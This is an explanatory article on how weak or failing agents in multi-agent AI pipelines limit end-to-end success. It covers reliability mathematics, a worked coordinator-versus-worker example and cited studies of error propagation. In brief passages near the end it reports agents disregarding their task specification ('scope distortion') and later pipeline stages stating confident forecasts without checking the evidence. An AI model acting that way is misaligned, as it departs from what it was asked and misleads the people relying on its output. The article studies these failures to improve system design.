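# Single points of failure in AI agent pipelines

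## Agent pipelines and single points of failure

In an agent pipeline, several AI agents pass work to one another to complete one task. Each agent is a language model with a role, instructions and usually some tools, such as a search engine, and it acts over several steps instead of answering once. People build pipelines partly because a long task overloads a single model. Every page the model reads stays in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, and the original question eventually becomes a small part of that text. Splitting the work gives each agent less to read, but it also makes the result depend on several models, possibly on one far more than the others.

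Engineers call a part whose failure brings down the whole system a single point of failure. The term fits agents only roughly, because a language model given a task it is unsuited to will often carry on and do it badly, whereas a pump that fails usually stops pumping.

### One question, from input to answer

A research assistant might consist of five agents: a coordinator, three search workers and a report writer. A user asks it which of Lyon, Turin and Zaragoza spent the most per resident on cycle lanes over the past five years.

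The question goes first to the coordinator, the agent that divides the task, assigns the parts, combines the results and decides when to stop. Many papers call it the orchestrator. Dividing this task is easy, with one city per worker, but writing the assignments is harder. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, Anthropic's account of its own research assistant, reports that each assignment needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. So the coordinator might ask the Turin worker for yearly spending on cycle lanes in euros, the city's population, and a source for each figure, preferably the municipal accounts.

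A worker is an agent that carries out an assigned part of a task, for example by searching, coding or calling tools. Many papers call it the executor. The three workers run at the same time, and each starts with only its own assignment in context. It searches, reads, perhaps searches again, and sends back a short report without the pages it read. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) describes an experimental system with nearly this design. Its coordinator can send out at most four rounds of sub-questions, and each worker has at most three turns to work on a sub-question.

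If the report on Zaragoza covers only three of the five years, the coordinator requests the missing figures. When they arrive, it ends the search and passes the question and the collected reports to the report writer, which calculates the spending per resident and writes the answer. In the system that Cai and colleagues built, the writer receives the question, the sub-questions and the workers' reports, but not the coordinator's reasoning or any of the pages the workers read.

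Real systems vary in the details. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent compiles the answer itself, and a separate agent then adds the citations. The suggested number of agents in its instructions is one for a simple fact, two to four for a direct comparison like the one above, and more than ten for complex research.

Planners and verifiers are also very common in the literature. A planner writes the plan that other agents carry out. A coordinator usually plans too, but a planner may hand over its plan and take no further part. A verifier checks another agent's plan or output before anyone uses it. The research assistant has no verifier. If its builders added one, they would have to choose where to put it, because a verifier that reads the assignments can catch mistakes that don't show in the finished report.

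### Four ways to connect the agents

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared four topologies with one another and with a single agent, and other researchers have since adopted the same four.

| Topology | Who exchanges messages | The research assistant in this form |
|---|---|---|
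| Independent | No agent with any other; the outputs meet only at the end | Three workers each attempt the whole question |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | Three workers search, share what they find between rounds and settle on an answer |
| Centralised | The coordinator with each worker | The arrangement described above |
| Hybrid | The coordinator with each worker, and workers with one another | The same, except that the worker on Turin can pass a useful source directly to the worker on Lyon |

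Systems with the same label can work differently. In the independent systems that Kim and colleagues tested, a final step joins the workers' outputs without comparing them, so a bad worker's text ends up in the result. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same label for a system that returns the first successful attempt, so one good worker is enough.

Only the centralised and hybrid forms have a coordinator. Kim and colleagues remark that the centralised design "creates a bottleneck at the orchestrator". This describes the structure, in which everything passes through one agent. Only an experiment can show whether a better model in that position would improve the answers.

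*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites commercial coding agents, open-source frameworks and large orchestration systems as examples of such systems in use. In a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, published in Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), 57% of organisations deployed agents for workflows with several stages and 16% for processes that cross several teams. A single agent can run a workflow with several stages, so the share of organisations using pipelines is probably lower than 57%.

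### What counts as a single point of failure

In reliability engineering, a single failure point is the failure of an item that would make the system fail and "is not compensated for by redundancy or alternative operational procedure". This definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a manual for predicting how equipment might fail and what would follow.

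The second condition often decides whether a component is a single point of failure. If the coordinator of the research assistant crashes and nothing can take over, the run ends, so the coordinator is a single point of failure. So is the report writer. Whether a search worker is one depends on the software around it. If the coordinator can give Turin to another worker, a crash delays the run by a few minutes. Otherwise the comparison lacks a city, and the worker is a single point of failure too, even though its job is small. In a similar case from practice, Anthropic reports that its lead agent waits for each batch of subagents to finish, so one slow search can block the entire system.

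The manual also requires analysts to define failure beforehand, in terms of performance and allowable limits. For a pipeline, the natural measure is end-to-end success, the share of whole tasks that the system completes correctly. A builder also has to set the lowest acceptable share, which people seldom do.

The manual's scope excludes software, so applying it to language models is an analogy. The analogy works well for the dependencies between parts but less well for how the parts fail.

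### Three ways for an agent to fail

An agent can stop because the model's server is down or a search never returns. It can also produce visibly bad output, such as an empty report, a refusal, or text in a format that the next program cannot read. Ordinary software can handle many of these failures by using a timer to detect when an agent has stopped responding, rejecting output that fails a format check, and trying again. Anthropic combines automatic retries with regular checkpoints from which an interrupted run can resume. It also found that telling an agent when a tool is failing and letting it adapt "works surprisingly well".

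A pipeline can also produce output that is plausible but wrong. Suppose the user asks what each city *spent* on cycle lanes, but the coordinator assigns the workers to find what each city *budgeted*. The workers find the budgets and report them correctly, with sources. The writer divides them by population and names a city. If one of the three councils left half its budget unspent, the answer may well be wrong, even though no program raised an error and every citation is accurate.

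Cai and colleagues report an example in which a system had to identify the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. With a strong model as coordinator, the system generated sub-questions about the earl's father and then the father's mother, and reached the correct answer, Margaret Montgomerie. With a very small model as coordinator (Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters), it generated a sub-question about the earl's mother instead. The worker correctly identified her as Anne Livingstone. The next sub-question was about Livingstone's parents, and the system gave the wrong final answer, Helenor Hay, even though every retrieval was accurate.

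Worker agents also make plausible errors. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its agents tended to choose pages written to rank highly in search engines over better sources such as academic PDFs. Anthropic lists this as one of the problems that automated tests miss.

The military manual has an entry for such cases, the undetectable failure, which no detection method reveals to the operator. This may be the most important kind of failure in agent pipelines because agents communicate in prose. A program can easily check that a report has three figures and three links, but it cannot as easily check that the figures are the ones the user needed. The next agent cannot check this much better, because it usually receives a summary without the evidence behind it.

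A weaker model also tends to fail quietly. When Cai and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B as the worker, it ran a second search in only 11 of 6,348 assignments, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, did so in about 40% of its own. The small model almost always reported after one search, even when that search fell short, rather than crashing.

Even strong models still fail visibly. Jiang and colleagues cite results on a test of open-ended tool use in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 passed only about half the tasks, and many of the failures were refusals or endless loops of tool calls. A builder can count refusals and loops from the logs, but counting plausible errors requires someone who knows the right answer.

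### Indispensable agents and limiting agents

A builder who wants to save money will at some point try a cheaper model in one of the roles. From here on, a downgrade means replacing the model behind one agent with a weaker one while keeping the agent's role, instructions and tools the same. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the model from the harness, the surrounding software that manages instructions, memory, tools and retries. A downgrade changes only the model.

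Lu and colleagues found that removing an agent altogether concentrates importance in the agents that hold the system together, such as the coordinator. In teams with a coordinator, they found that changing an agent's model instead spreads importance much more widely.

An agent can be indispensable to a system without being its capability bottleneck, and vice versa. It is indispensable if the system cannot run without it. It is the capability bottleneck if its quality limits end-to-end success more than any other agent's does, so downgrading it reduces success the most.

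The system built by Cai and colleagues needs its search workers, since the writer has no reports to work from without them, but a very weak model can do their job with little loss of accuracy. With a strong coordinator, switching the workers from the large model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Qwen3-1.7B lowered the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 41.8% to 39.2%. Making the same switch for the coordinator, with the workers already on the small model, lowered it from 39.2% to 27.9%. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), the size of the workers' model mattered even less when the coordinator used step-by-step reasoning. Scores on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, stayed between 23.0 and 23.6 whether the workers had 1.7, 8 or 32 billion parameters.

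A system that separates planning from execution needs a planner, but that role can also tolerate a weaker model. In *DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better as the planner (57.8%) than the generally more capable Claude Opus 4.5 (54.2% to 56.0%). *DCAS* suggests that Opus's plans may have assumed more reasoning than the much smaller executor could manage. If so, calling a model "weaker" can be misleading without specifying its role and the other models it works with.

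A component can also limit the result without being a single point of failure. Suppose the operators of the research assistant keep a second copy of the coordinator running, ready to take over within a second. By the military definition, the coordinator is then no longer a single point of failure for crashes, because redundancy compensates for them. But both copies use the same model. If that model tends to confuse budgets with spending, the second copy will probably confuse them too, and the coordinator will limit the answers as much as before. The same can happen with the workers. Any of the three could take over another's city, so none is indispensable. But if none of them can read the scanned accounts that contain the decisive figures, the workers limit the result however good the coordinator is.

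Let *S* be the end-to-end success of a system with its usual models, and *S*ᵢ its success after downgrading agent *i* alone. The question is how large the drop, *S* − *S*ᵢ, is and why it is so much larger for some agents than for others.

Published advice conflicts on whether the planner or the workers need the stronger model. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to build agent systems, states that the planner "can use a cheaper model". Cai and colleagues recommend the reverse, a strong coordinator with small workers. Jiang and colleagues found that the planner was the bottleneck in some domains and the executor in others. They also found that the executor, which does most of the reading, typically cost about six times as much per task as the planner, so a builder considering only cost would economise there first. On the questions that Cai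 and colleagues studied, doing so reduces accuracy only slightly, but it could reduce accuracy greatly in a domain where execution is the bottleneck.

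## Why equal faults have unequal effects

The drop *S* − *S*ᵢ depends on how much worse agent *i* does its own part after the downgrade and on how often that part decides whether the whole task succeeds. Reliability engineers worked out the mathematics for machines decades ago. It fits agents only roughly, but it shows which features of a pipeline can make one agent matter much more than the others, and it rules out one popular explanation.

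### Components in series

The first ten V-1 missiles, which Germany developed during the Second World War, all failed, even though their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. As Høyland and Rausand recount in *A brief history of reliability* (1994), Robert Lusser came in as a consultant and found a general reason. If a system works only when every component works, and the components fail independently of one another, then its reliability is the product of theirs:

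*R* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

This is Lusser's law, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that component *i* works. A hundred parts that each work 99% of the time make a system that works 37% of the time.

Engineers draw such systems as reliability block diagrams. Each component is a block, and the system works if a path of working blocks connects one end to the other. Blocks in series lie on a single path, so one failure breaks it. Blocks in parallel lie on alternative paths, so the group fails only if all of them fail. The diagram shows what the result depends on, not when the components run. The research assistant's three search workers run at the same time, but they are in series in the diagram because the comparison needs all three cities.

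Lusser's law is also the basis of a common warning about agents. *The Delegation Cliff* (Pan, 2026) points out that an agent that gets 95% of its steps right has a 60% chance of completing ten steps without an error, and a 36% chance of completing twenty. (Pan calls fifty steps "a coin flip", but the formula gives 8%.) This is a good reason to worry about long tasks, but it doesn't explain why one agent would matter more than another. If ten agents in series each have a reliability of 0.95 and one of them drops to 0.80, the chance of success falls from 60% to 50% whichever agent it is. In a plain series, the chance of success is the product of the agents' reliabilities, so the same proportional fall in any one of them has the same effect.

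### Birnbaum's importance measure

In 1969 Z. W. Birnbaum proposed a way to measure how much a system depends on one component. The importance of component *i* is the system's reliability when the component works, minus its reliability when the component fails:

*I*ᵢ = *R*(*i* works) − *R*(*i* fails)

In the lecture slides *Component Importance*, Rausand shows that *I*ᵢ equals the probability that component *i* is critical, meaning that the other components are in a state where the system works if and only if *i* works. In a series, the system always fails when *i* fails, so *I*ᵢ is the product of the other components' reliabilities. This makes the least reliable component the most important, but usually not by much. In the same series, a component with a reliability of 0.95 is only 4% more important than one with 0.99.

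Rausand also shows that the system's reliability rises in a straight line with *p*ᵢ as long as the other components stay the same. The cost of a downgrade is therefore

*S* − *S*ᵢ = *I*ᵢ × (*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ′)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that agent *i* does its entire part correctly with its usual model, and *p*ᵢ′ the same probability with the weaker one. An agent can be expensive to downgrade because its importance is high, because its own reliability falls a long way, or both.

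### What breaks the symmetry

Downgrading an agent tends to do more harm if the task uses that agent many times, if its mistakes are seldom caught and retried, if its work is hard enough that a weaker model does it noticeably worse, and if no other agent can substitute for it. The lack of a substitute raises *I*ᵢ, and the other three factors widen the fall from *p*ᵢ to *p*ᵢ′.

If a coordinator must make *n* correct decisions to complete a task, and makes each one correctly with probability *p*, its reliability is *p*ⁿ, so small differences in *p* between models compound. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this to estimate that a model can complete about ln *s* / ln *p* steps with probability *s*. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 69 steps when *p* is 0.99 and fewer than 7 when *p* is 0.90.

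Their experiment shows how easily a short test can hide the difference. They gave seven models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger models kept going for much longer, and even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. These models had to answer without reasoning step by step. Reasoning models last far longer, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. But a builder who compares two coordinators on single decisions could still miss a difference that appears over ten. Workers repeat steps too, and one that needs forty searches to find a single figure may do so more often than the coordinator.

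Retries work in the other direction. If a worker succeeds with probability *p*, the system notices a failure with probability *d*, and the worker then gets one more attempt, its reliability becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*

In a centralised pipeline, the coordinator reviews every worker's report and can send a bad one back, but often no agent reviews the coordinator's decisions in the same way.

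The size of *d* depends on the kind of failure. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and made their tools time out, disappear, reject a renamed parameter or return a plausible wrong value. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, so some of the apparent detections would have happened anyway. A tool result isn't quite the same as a worker's report, but a *d* of 0.9 looks realistic for a worker that crashes and optimistic for one that reports the wrong figure.

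Whether anyone corrects a mistake can matter more than who made it first. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. Bad collective decisions and failures to correct errors outweighed isolated mistakes in the first round.

A parallel substitute protects the system even when nobody notices the failure. Suppose two workers research Turin independently, each with a reliability of 0.95, and the system needs only one of them to be right. Their combined reliability is 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9975. Each worker is now critical only when the other fails, so downgrading one of them to 0.80 lowers the pair's reliability only to 0.99. This assumes that something can tell which report is right. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026)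 treats the rule that combines the agents' answers as a component that can fail. The system then fails at least as often as that rule does, however many agents contribute. In the research assistant, the coordinator would probably choose between the reports, so duplicating the workers would make the system depend on the coordinator even more.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of a second route by disrupting messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs, for example by dropping or corrupting them. A flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks, against 3.3% for a sequential one and 3.2% for a hierarchical one. Nearly all of the difference came from faults in the handoff of evidence to the agent that checks or decides, because the flat system often had another path to the same evidence. When the fault hit an earlier request or observation, the arrangements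 differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. These results show that more agents help only where one of them provides another path to what the system needs. They don't measure the effect of switching to a weaker model, because the faults were in the messages.

Difficulty is the one cause that a block diagram cannot show. If both models can do a job almost perfectly, the downgrade barely reduces accuracy, even in an agent that everything depends on. If the job is beyond the weaker model, the loss can be large in any position. A coordinator that divides every comparison by city may have an easier job than a worker that reads scanned municipal accounts. Cai and colleagues found that a small model lowered accuracy far more as coordinator than as worker, but that result combines the effect of difficulty with those of the other three causes. To separate them, a builder would have to test each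 model on each job alone.

### A worked example

In the research assistant example, leaving out the report writer, the coordinator makes ten decisions, each right with probability 0.99. Each of the three workers succeeds with probability 0.95. The system detects 90% of worker failures and allows one retry. These numbers are illustrative.

1. The coordinator gets all ten decisions right with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.9044.
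2. A worker succeeds, at once or on the retry, with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.99275.
3. All three workers succeed with probability 0.99275³ = 0.9784.
4. The system succeeds with probability 0.9044 × 0.9784 = 0.885, or 88.5%.

If a weaker coordinator makes each decision correctly with probability 0.90, the chance of ten correct decisions falls to 0.90¹⁰ = 0.3487, and the system's chance of success falls to 0.3487 × 0.9784, or 34.1%.

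If one worker's success rate per attempt instead drops from 0.95 to 0.80, its probability of success with a retry is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.944. The system then succeeds with probability 0.9044 × 0.944 × 0.99275², or 84.1%.

Birnbaum's measure of importance is similar for the two agents, at 0.98 for the coordinator and 0.89 for the worker. The losses differ so much because the downgrade lowers the coordinator's reliability by 0.556 and the worker's by only 0.049.

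Without retries, the baseline is 0.9044 × 0.95³, or 77.5%, and the worker downgrade lowers it to 0.9044 × 0.80 × 0.95², or 65.3%. The same calculation with only one coordinator decision can separate the effect of repetition from the effect of recovery.

| Coordinator decisions | Worker retries | Usual models | Coordinator downgraded | One worker downgraded | Extra cost of the coordinator downgrade |
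|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 84.9% | 77.2% | 71.5% | −5.7 points |
| 1 | One | 96.9% | 88.1% | 92.1% | 4.0 points |
| 10 | None | 77.5% | 29.9% | 65.3% | 35.4 points |
| 10 | One | 88.5% | 34.1% | 84.1% | 50.0 points |

With one decision and no retries, downgrading the worker does more harm because its reliability falls further. Going from one decision to ten shifts the comparison by 41 points if the workers have no retries and by 46 if they do. Giving the workers a retry shifts it by 10 points with one decision and by 15 with ten. The added decisions therefore account for 74% to 83% of the total shift, depending on which change comes first, and the retry accounts for the rest.

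That split, however, counts the workers' ability to recover from errors but not the coordinator's lack of it. Making ten decisions does so much damage here largely because the coordinator can't retry any of them. If the system also caught 90% of the coordinator's wrong decisions and let it decide again, the downgraded coordinator would give 80.8% instead of 34.1%, and the gap between the two downgrades would shrink from 50 points to about 11.

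The result also depends on the size of the downgrades. In this example, the coordinator's error rate rises tenfold and the worker's only fourfold. If the coordinator's error rate also rose fourfold, to 4% per decision, the system would succeed 65.0% of the time, still much less than the 84.1% with one downgraded worker. A builder who switches the workers to a cheaper model would probably switch all three, which would lower the success rate to 76.1%.

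With other numbers, the worker matters more. Suppose the weaker model gets 98% of the coordinator's decisions right because they are easy, but its reliability falls to 0.40 on the worker's harder job. Downgrading the coordinator then gives 79.9%, and downgrading the worker gives 54.9%.

With a lower detection rate, the worker's advantage shrinks but doesn't disappear. At the 58.8% detection rate that Kraishan found for plausible wrong values, the baseline is 84.6%, and downgrading the worker lowers it to 77.3%, a loss of about 7 points instead of 4.

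### Where real agents differ

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that each piece of work is either right or wrong, and that workers never repair a bad plan. Real agents depart from all three assumptions, and not always in ways that favour the coordinator.

The most important assumption is that the coordinator's decisions are independent. Suppose instead that the weaker coordinator makes all ten decisions correctly on the 90% of tasks that suit it and goes wrong from the start on the other 10%. If the stronger coordinator's errors cluster in the same way, ten decisions are no riskier than one, and the gap is 4 points instead of 50, as in the second row of the table. Real coordinators are probably somewhere in between. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model" but not a confirmed law.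 It describes outcomes as bimodal, with runs tending either to go fine or to derail badly, which suggests that errors do cluster.

Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues edited models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes, and found that accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Larger models were also affected, but reasoning models were not. In the worked example, this wouldn't make a wrong coordinator decision do more damage, since one wrong decision already loses the task. It matters for retries, because a worker often makes its second attempt with the failed one still in its context. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an early coding agent built on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that difference may be due to harder edits,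 in which case starting the retry with a clean context wouldn't help much. If whatever made the first attempt fail always makes the second fail too, the retry is worthless and the success rates are the lower ones in the table's third row.

Agents can also fail together, for example because they share a model. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Rausand warns that the standard definition of Birnbaum's measure is then unusable. Miziuła and Navarro, in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components*, explain that definitions of the measure that agree for independent components differ for dependent ones. In a pipeline, a hard question might cause every agent to fail. Comparing the runs in which a worker succeeded with those in which it failed would then overstate how much a better worker could help.

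Treating work as simply right or wrong also loses information. A report on Zaragoza that covers four of the five years may still be enough to rank the cities. Tunctürk and colleagues give an example from their test, in which three models extracted hazard codes for chemicals and a vote decided on each code separately. If two models each omit a different code, both have failed, but the vote still recovers both codes.

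Reliability theory has measures for components with several levels of performance. *The Importance of an Item in a Multistate System*, by Dharmadhikari and Naik-Nimbalkar, proposes one that values each state of a component by its effect on the usefulness of the whole system. They found that a component's perfect state contributes most if better performance never makes the system less useful, but that otherwise the best state is not obvious. That condition can't be assumed to hold for agents, because *DCAS* found that the generally stronger model was the worse planner for a small executor.

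Finally, a worker can sometimes correct a bad plan. If the coordinator asks for budgets when the user probably needs spending, a worker might notice and report both. If workers repair half of the coordinator's wrong decisions, the baseline in the example rises to 93.1%, and the coordinator downgrade lowers it to 58.6%. The loss is 34 points instead of 54, still far more than the loss from the worker downgrade.

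Half is probably too high an estimate. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, when a disrupted message had a recorded effect on later work, only about a tenth of runs still succeeded. That experiment used damaged messages, and a worker may find a poor plan easier or harder to spot. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that evidence against the error was available before the failure in 68 of them, but agents acted on it in only seven. Because they studied only failures, their figures leave out runs in which an agent noticed the problem and saved the task.

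## How a coordinator's mistake spreads, and what failure logs record

In the worked example above, the weaker coordinator does so much damage largely because no other agent catches its wrong decisions. Whether real workers could catch them depends on what the workers can see, which differs across the coordinator's four jobs. The table gives an example from the research assistant for each job.

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Example of a mistake | Could a worker notice? |
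|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the task | The user's question | A list of parts | The parts cover budgets instead of spending | No, because each part makes sense by itself |
| Assigning the parts | The list of parts and the available workers | An instruction for each worker | The instruction for Turin doesn't say which years to cover | Often, because the gap is in the text it receives |
| Combining the results | The workers' reports | The answer, or the material for it | One city's five-year total ends up beside the others' yearly averages | No, because it sees only its own report |
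| Deciding when to stop | The reports so far | Another round of work, or the end of the search | The search ends with three of Zaragoza's five years | Partly, because the Zaragoza worker can flag the gap but can't extend the search |

### Dividing the task

When a coordinator divides a question wrongly, the error is hard to catch because a worker can answer the wrong sub-question correctly. One question in the experiments by Cai and colleagues was about the 7th Earl of Eglinton's paternal grandmother. The small coordinator produced a sub-question about the earl's mother instead of his father, and the worker, which received only that sub-question, output the correct answer, Anne Livingstone.

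Cai and colleagues require every sub-question to make sense without the coordinator's context, and this one did. If the user had wanted the *maternal* grandmother, asking for the mother of Hugh Montgomerie would have been the right first step, and the worker would have received exactly the same text. The worker therefore could not have detected the mistake from its input, and neither could a stronger model.

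The argument applies only when the wrong part is a sensible question by itself. A worker asked for Turin's spending in a future year, for example, could report the problem.

The coordinator and the agent that wrote the answer had a better chance of catching the mistake, because both had the original question. When the first report came back, the coordinator could have seen that a mother was the wrong relative, but it asked for Livingstone's parents instead. The writing agent also had the sub-questions and reports, so it could have spotted the mismatch too. But the reports contained nothing about the earl's father, and the agent couldn't send a worker to find out. Unless it already knew the answer, the best it could have done was decline to give one.

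A builder could pass the user's question to every worker. This uses a little more context and gives workers a chance to notice a wrong plan, but they may not act on it. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, agents that had evidence of an error seldom acted on it.

Cai and colleagues conclude that no amount of good execution can make up for a fundamentally flawed plan. Their experiments don't test this directly, because they never paired a weak coordinator with a stronger worker. The earl's grandmother is only one example. For mistakes of this kind, though, the argument from identical inputs supports their conclusion.

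### Assigning the parts

A coordinator assigns a part by choosing who or what will handle it and then writing the instruction. Some systems leave the choice to keyword rules. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a rule with a language model on 26 tasks, each needing one of four treatments, such as a direct tool call or further division. The rule was right on all 16 tasks whose labels matched their purpose and wrong on all ten whose labels were missing or misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used the task descriptions, got all 26 right. A simple text-matching method that also used the descriptions got those ten right, so these choices didn't need a powerful model.

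Coordinating a long task is much harder. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a range of models in charge of seven workers on 679 tasks in simulated environments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the most individual steps right (60.8%) but completed only 29.3% of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 53.3% of the steps right and completed 44.1% of the tasks. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

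Some coordinators performed worse when they reasoned more. When Zhu and colleagues lowered GPT-5's reasoning effort, the share of correct steps rose from 25.1% to 30.2%. They suggest that the model's reasoning text draws attention away from the instructions and the workers' reports. The result may not hold generally, since step-by-step reasoning helped the coordinator in the study of small agents described earlier.

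The same coordinators were often good at detecting and recovering from worker errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97 out of 100 on a measure of this ability and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92, but DeepSeek-R1 scored only 25. A capable coordinator can therefore protect the system from worker errors, although workers can do little when the coordinator itself is wrong.

Even when a coordinator picks the right worker, its instruction can leave out something the worker needs. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments. No agent could look up another department's data, so each depended on the messages it received. The next agent could fail if a message gave too little context, or be misled if it gave too much. Many models could do the individual jobs, but they succeeded markedly less often on tasks that had to pass through several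 agents. The company had no central coordinator, so every agent that delegated work took on part of the coordinator's job and could do it badly.

A worker can notice a gap in its instruction, but it may guess instead of asking. When Chen, Gu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ambiguous instructions in a chain of calculations, it reached the right final result in 30% of runs. In a later comparison of three models, the more capable Opus 4.8 did so in 10%. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a classification of failures among agents with private information, lists "scope distortion" as a delegation failure. It describes this as a form of disobeying the task specification that gets worse when each agent has its own context.

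### Combining the results

A coordinator can have every report it needs and still get the answer wrong. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents combine information into an answer in teams without an assigned coordinator. It divided the data for 30 kinds of algorithmic task, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, equally among 2 to 100 agents running the same model. The agents decided what to share and with whom, and each had to submit the complete answer.

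DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, had an average success rate of 36.9%. Part of the difficulty came from dividing the data between agents. A single GPT-OSS-120B agent with all the data solved 96.7% of the easiest tasks and 80.0% of the hardest, while two agents with the same data divided between them solved 82.0% and 41.0%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate competently but fail to reason with the data they have gathered. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% for partial correctness on the easiest tasks but only 62.0% for full success. But the partial score on those tasks counts agents whose answers were close to correct, and an answer may be slightly off because the agent is missing a little of the data. Their failure analysis is more direct evidence. It covers about 300 runs, about half of which succeeded. In 28.6% of the runs, agents had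 received all the data and still calculated wrongly, in one case submitting 619 instead of 620.

The agents couldn't agree in 29.9% of runs, some of which also fall into other categories. Such disagreement would matter less in a pipeline with a coordinator, because only one agent has to produce the answer, but that agent then has to process everything. In the *Silo-Bench* experiments, one agent sometimes started collecting the others' data without being told to. This worked well for finding a maximum but lowered success on the hardest tasks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the amount of data the collecting agent had to handle.

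Combining agents' answers can also discard a correct one. Chen, Gu and colleagues cite an experiment on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in which at least one agent was right in 95.5% of cases but the combined system was right in only 87.4%. An agent whose correct answer is discarded has already finished its work and usually never sees the combined answer.

### Deciding when to stop

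Stopping too early was the most common failure in the *Silo-Bench* runs, at 37.2%. In one task with 100 agents, an agent contacted only 28 of them before submitting 208 instead of the correct answer, 114. An agent that stops this early is missing much of the data. That is a more basic problem than poor reasoning, which Liu and colleagues emphasise over poor communication.

More checking would not necessarily have helped. Agents did some form of checking in over 95% of runs, whether the runs succeeded or failed, and successful runs finished in fewer rounds. The agents seem to have lacked a reliable way to tell whether they had enough information.

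Zhu and colleagues describe coordinators that lost track of the task and then either repeated the same steps or stopped too soon. A builder can detect the repetition with a simple step limit, but a premature stop is harder to detect because it produces an answer that looks like any other.

Later agents may make the problem worse by sounding certain. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which later stages gave a confident probability without checking that earlier stages had found substantial evidence.

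### How position affects the damage

An error early in a chain can reach more agents than one near the end. Chen, Gu and colleagues built chains of three to seven calculations, each using the previous result. In 750 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, they introduced a fault at the first stage and counted how many later stages it corrupted.

A broken tool corrupted no later stages, because the model detected the error and did the calculation itself. The other faults were harder to detect, and corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in the shortest chain and 4.67 in the longest. Polluted context, conflicting outputs and premature action did the most damage, spreading to every later stage. Ambiguous instructions did slightly less, because the model sometimes guessed the intended meaning.

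These numbers call for some caution. Each stage depended on the one before, so an uncorrected error was bound to spread, and Chen, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this design partly explains the growth. They also used a single Claude agent for all the stages rather than several agents with separate contexts.

Retrying didn't repair the hidden faults, because they were still there on the second attempt. When the model received a trusted copy of the earlier value and permission to correct mistakes, it recovered in 67% of cases. With the same permission but no trusted copy, it recovered in only 8%. The model could repair the error if it had something independent to compare the value with, but a worker that sees only its own sub-question doesn't have that.

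An error that spreads further doesn't necessarily do more harm to end-to-end success. If the report writer swaps two cities in the last sentence, no later stage is affected, but the answer is just as wrong as if the coordinator had misread the question. An early error wastes more work, but it also passes through more agents that might catch it. Early errors are therefore especially dangerous only when later agents can't recognise them.

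When the coordinator divides the task, its mistakes reach every worker, and the workers often can't recognise them. By the time it combines the results or decides to stop, few or no other agents remain to check it.

### Who gets the blame

If coordinators' mistakes are so hard to catch, they should probably cause a large share of failures. Researchers have tested this by reading the logs of failed runs and deciding what went wrong, but their results conflict.

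*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, the best-known classification of such failures, which identifies 14 kinds from runs of seven popular agent frameworks. In the version based on 1,642 runs, about 44% of the failures concern system design, 32% misalignment between agents and 24% the checking of results. The categories describe what went wrong but don't identify the agent responsible. Disobeying the task specification, for instance, could mean that the coordinator ignored the word "spent" or that a worker ignored the period it was told to cover.

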